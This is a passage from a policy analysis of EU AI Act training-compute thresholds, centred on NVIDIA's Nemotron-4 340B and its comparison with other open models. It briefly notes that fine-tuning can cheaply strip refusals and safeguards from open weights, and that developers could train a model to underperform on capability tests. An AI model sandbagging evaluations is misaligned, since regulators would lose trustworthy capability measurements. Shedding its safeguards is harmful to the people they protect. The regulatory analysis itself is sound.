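The threshold may change before NVIDIA has to act. The European Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. In May 2026, a note in the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The Act's text as amended to 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission's website still refers providers to the July 2025 guidelines. If the Commission raised the threshold to 2×10^25 FLOP or more before August 2027, Nemotron-4 340B would fall below it and NVIDIA would have no presumption to rebut.

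### Who answers for modified copies

Anyone with enough hardware can download Nemotron-4 340B, retrain it and publish the result. The European Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third of the original model's training compute.

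A third of Nemotron-4 340B's original training compute is about 6×10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on roughly 3 trillion more tokens. At the speed NVIDIA reached in pretraining, that would take 6,144 H100 chips about a month. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, but NVIDIA has published enough to estimate it. A company that passed the limit would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, although its documentation would need to cover only the modification.

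Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third limit. NVIDIA turned the model from a text predictor into an assistant with about 3.5×10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning, less than 1% of the limit. Removing the assistant's refusals would probably take even less. Someone who removed them and published the result would not become a provider under the one-third test, even if the modified copy were more dangerous. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

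Responsibility for smaller changes seems to stay with NVIDIA. The Commission makes those who modify a model extensively responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how extensive changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones. A risk assessment for an open-weights model would then have to consider both how the model behaves as released and how users can change it with fine-tuning that takes little compute.

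### What counts when the model trains others

Nemotron-4 340B can also influence models that contain none of its weights, through the training data it generates. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a new model's total if the data is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. For example, Akter and colleagues released 138 billion tokens of mathematical conversations, which took roughly 9×10^22 FLOP to generate. A company that trains on them adds none of that compute to its total.

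The developer of the new model, often called the student, also does not count the compute used to train the parent model that generated the data. Without this rule, any student of Nemotron-4 340B would start at 1.8×10^25 FLOP, already above the threshold.

Another company could train an 8-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 1 trillion private tokens generated by Nemotron-4 340B. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, so generating the data would take 2 × 340 billion × 1 trillion = 6.8×10^23 FLOP. Training the student would take 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8×10^22 FLOP. The total would be about 7% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and generating the data would account for more than 90% of that total.

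| Source of the 1 trillion training tokens | Generation (FLOP) | Student's training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, every sample kept | 6.8×10^23 | 4.8×10^22 | 7.3×10^23 | 7% |
| Private, one sample in ten kept | 6.8×10^24 | 4.8×10^22 | 6.8×10^24 | 68% |
| Publicly accessible | not counted | 4.8×10^22 | 4.8×10^22 | 0.5% |

The company would have to generate nearly 15 trillion tokens and discard all but 1 trillion to reach 10^25 FLOP. It would need fewer tokens if it graded the samples with Nemotron's Reward model and the compute for grading counted. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model but do not mention the compute used to run one. Their general rule is to count whatever contributed to the student's capabilities, which suggests that grading counts. Grading 1 trillion tokens would add 6.8×10^23 FLOP.

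The student might even fall outside the basic rules for general-purpose models. Compute used to generate training data counts only when a provider is assessing whether a model has systemic risk. For the 10^23 FLOP test, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which here is 4.8×10^22 FLOP. The student would exceed 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The test is indicative, but a model below it can still be a general-purpose model if it is unusually versatile.

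If a developer builds a model by merging existing weights or starting from them, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. The total for a smaller model pruned from Nemotron-4 340B would therefore include the original's 1.8×10^25 FLOP, while the total for a model trained on its output but not built from its weights would not.

The position is less clear when NVIDIA trains the student itself. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes any later development of that model by the same provider. The guidelines list distillation, which means training a student model on a parent model's outputs, among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. But they also exclude the parent's training compute from the student's total, even when the parent and student are the same model.

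The two rules are compatible if the lifecycle rule determines which model is under assessment and the distillation rule determines what to count for it. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-H models partly on text generated by Nemotron-4 340B. A Nemotron-H model with its own large pretraining run would start a new lifecycle, and NVIDIA would not count Nemotron-4 340B's training compute towards it. If NVIDIA instead made a small model by distillation alone, the Commission could treat it as a further version of Nemotron-4 340B, with the same classification however little compute the distillation took. The guidelines do not specify how large a student model's own training run must be to make it a new model.

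## Other open models and the dispute over compute thresholds

The argument for a compute threshold is that models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Open models are a good test of the first claim because their developers often publish parameter and token counts, which anyone can use to calculate training compute.

### Models on both sides of the line

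Alibaba released Qwen2-72B in June 2024, the same month as Nemotron-4 340B. It has 72 billion parameters, and *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives its training data as 7 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.0×10^24 FLOP, a sixth of Nemotron's total.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* compares the Nemotron and Qwen2 base models on six tests. Qwen2 was ahead on MMLU (84.2 to 81.1) and HumanEval (64.6 to 57.3). Nemotron was ahead on the other four, including BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems (85.4 to 82.4). Its lead on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, looks too large to be real (94.3 to 68.9), since two other open models of the time scored above 90. Qwen2's figure probably comes from a different way of scoring the test. Excluding ARC-Challenge, the two models were roughly even,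 although Nemotron was trained with six times as much compute.

Alibaba's experiments suggest one reason training compute can be a poor measure of a model's capability. When the company relaxed its quality filter, its training set grew from 7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens, but the model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. Training on all 12 trillion tokens takes 71% more compute, so a regulator counting FLOP would have treated the result as a substantially bigger model.

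Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about twice as much compute as Nemotron. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the total as 3.8×10^25 FLOP, for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta also tested Nemotron alongside two of its own models:

| Test of the aligned models | Llama 3.1 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
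| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 66.4 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 80.5 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.0 | 41.1 | 73.8 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 84.8 | 86.5 | 88.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B beat Llama 3.1 70B on every test Meta reported, so within one family, trained in much the same way, more compute did mean more capability. Across families the pattern breaks. Llama 3.1 70B took about a third of Nemotron's compute and beat it on nine of the ten tests for which Meta had a Nemotron score. (Meta chose the tests, and Nemotron's prompts were not the same on all of them.)

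DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a harder case for the threshold. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active on each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models, says it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Training took 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, while NVIDIA's published step times imply about 13 million H100 hours for Nemotron.

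The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's base model scored well above the Llama 3.1 405B base model on multilingual, coding and mathematics tests. The comparison with Nemotron is indirect, but Llama 3.1 405B beat Nemotron on all ten of Meta's tests, so there is little doubt that DeepSeek's model is stronger than Nemotron too.

NVIDIA's recent models are also below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, has 55 billion active parameters, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6×10^24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the model's accuracy as on a par with that of other leading open models.

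The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super followed in October 2026. NVIDIA started with the weights of an earlier model, which according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 12.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. That training took 1.9×10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA then trained the model on roughly 1.2 trillion more tokens, mostly by distillation from Ultra. In distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that Ultra gives to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token that came next. The extra training and the compute used to run Ultra bring the total to about 2.1×10^24 FLOP, a ninth of Nemotron-4 340B's. This excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would have to use almost four times that total for the model to reach the 10^25 threshold.

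*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a score of 51.78%, higher than Ultra's, on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on problems in real software projects. Nemotron-4 340B could hardly attempt such work because it can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, while the new model can take in a million.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Side of 10^25 |
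|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8×10^25 | above |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | below |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | below |
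| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6×10^24 | below |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 12.7 billion | 26 trillion | 2.1×10^24 | below |

The two models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold are the two large dense models from mid-2024. The table is a small sample and excludes closed models, many of which used far more compute. But the most capable open model in the table is below the threshold, so the threshold is a poor way to identify it.

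### Why regulators count compute anyway

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, gives the Commission's reasons for using it. General-purpose models vary too much for the Commission to list precisely the capabilities that define one, and a FLOP count at least combines model size and training data size in a single number.

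Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the link depends on three imperfect correlations: between compute and a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), between loss and capability, and between capability and risk. They therefore want to use the threshold only as a first filter. Exceeding it would trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

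Heim and Koessler argue that low cost and early availability matter more than precision in a first filter. A developer can calculate compute from its plans before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer who wants a low score on a capability test can train the model to do badly on it. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. At the $1.80 per hour that Heim and Koessler assume for an H100, Nemotron's 13 million chip-hours would have cost about $23 million.

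The comparisons above fit this defence better than they may seem to. It is acceptable for a filter of this kind to catch models that turn out to be harmless, and Nemotron-4 340B may now be one. Missing a model that matters is more serious, because models that pass the filter get no further scrutiny.

### How the link to capability weakens

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that such misses will become common. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes gains like this to cleaner data and better training methods, which require little or no extra compute.

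Some of Hooker's evidence is about parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Small models improved partly because developers trained them on much more text, which raised their compute. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 3 models for far longer than would make the best use of training compute. Qwen2 and DeepSeek-V3 are better evidence for her point because their training compute was low.

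Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are gradual progress, not a way of evading the rules, and that regulators can lower the threshold to keep pace. They acknowledge the drawback that a lower threshold would cover more start-ups and university groups as training at any given scale gets cheaper.

Distillation also weakens the link, because a student model benefits from training compute that its developer does not have to repeat. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models after pretraining, so part of the 70B model's lead over Nemotron may come from a model above the threshold. Meyers and colleagues argue that a small distilled model probably inherits risks from its parent, even when its own compute is far below the threshold. They do not measure how much risk carries over, and a student may lack the rare or difficult abilities that concern regulators most.

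The Commission's lifecycle rule partly addresses this problem when the same company made both models. But even with all of Ultra's training compute added, Nemotron 3.5 Super's total would be about 8.7×10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold.

Developers can also use more compute after training, by having a model reason at length or make several attempts and choose among them. NVIDIA ran copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super in parallel and had the model check their work. This raised its score on DeepSWE, another software engineering test, from 24.6% to 34.5% without additional training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP would perform like an unimproved one trained with 1.5×10^25.

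Heim and Koessler answer that the same techniques also help larger models, often more, so the ranking of models by capability should change little. This is a good reply if the aim is to find the most advanced models, which the AI Act uses to define high-impact capabilities, but a weaker one if the aim is to find models with a particular dangerous capability, because a model below the threshold may have it regardless of what larger models can do. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

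Counting the later computation itself would be hard. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold including it would depend on how each person uses the model as well as on the model. It also notes that existing methods reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

Two of Hooker's other objections are weaker here. She asks whether regulators should count all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. Multiplying active parameters by tokens accounts for all the arithmetic, because an expert does no computation on tokens routed to other experts. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count would give 6×10^25 FLOP, most of which DeepSeek never performed. She also objects that a FLOP count is the same for a model with safety training and one without. For open weights, treating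 the two alike is arguably correct, because anyone who downloads the model can train the safeguards away.

### Moving the line, or looking past it

By spring 2025, the Commission faced two problems with its compute threshold. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

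Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts itself, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, a line that stays a factor of ten below the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's estimates show how this would have worked:

- In June 2024 the largest known run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0×10^25 FLOP. The line would have been at 5×10^24, with Nemotron-4 340B above it and Qwen2-72B below.
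- In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26. The line would have risen to 4.6×10^25, and both Nemotron and Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped out.

A rule like this stops covering old models without anyone having to argue for it, but it would still have missed DeepSeek-V3. It also assumes that a model becomes less of a concern when someone trains a bigger one. Compute alone does not show this, though it may be true if society has had time to adapt, for example by fixing the software flaws the old model could find.

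Under the AI Act, models that the compute threshold misses can still be designated, and Regnier noted that designation can rest on a model's capabilities. The criteria also include the number of users, which Meyers and colleagues consider a better simple measure than FLOP because it reflects how many people a model could affect and is harder to manipulate. They expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, since it will deal with a manageable number of companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in these rules, were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, though the views are the authors' own.

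### Why open weights change the argument

Most of these alternatives work best after release. That is a tolerable weakness for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but any check that might stop an open-weights release has to happen beforehand.

Compute is the only measure in this debate that is firmly known before a model is released. Even a regulator that waited until Nemotron-4 340B passed 10^25 FLOP would have had some warning, because the remaining 4.1 trillion tokens took another 40 days at NVIDIA's reported speed. User numbers do not exist before release, and afterwards nobody can count the people running private copies. Capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained. They are also harder to do properly for open weights, because the tester has to consider what users could add. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model themselves to find out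 what it can be made to do.

Designation has the same problem with timing. If the Commission concluded that an open model below the compute threshold posed systemic risk, it could impose duties on the developer, but copies of the model would remain in circulation. The Commission could in principle learn of such a model earlier through the duty to notify, but below the threshold that depends on the developer deciding that its own model is among the most advanced in the world.

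The threshold is most useful for open models, where failing to flag a model also matters most. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the threshold compute, so it would have triggered no automatic warning. Lowering the threshold to 3×10^24 FLOP would have covered it, along with Qwen2-72B and probably many models of no particular concern.

Meyers and colleagues warn that the Act may also discourage developers from releasing weights, because a company can acquire duties concerning uses it cannot monitor. A developer close to the threshold could avoid some of these duties by keeping its model closed, which would deprive researchers and smaller companies of it.

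### The American line at 10^26

US rules and proposals mostly set the threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and Nemotron-4 340B used less than a fifth of that. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their security measures and the results of adversarial tests. Heim and Koessler noted that no model had officially reached that level by July 2024. The order was therefore aimed at future models, while the EU's threshold already covered existing ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that even without a formal threshold, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is.

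California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would also have made data centres check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train such a model (discussed in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked an expert group for advice. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommended that lawmakers be able to change both the metric and the number. SB 53, a narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

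In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, again starting at 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. Export controls can do little to restrict a file that anyone can download. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The EU, by contrast, withdraws its open-source exemptions from models above its threshold.
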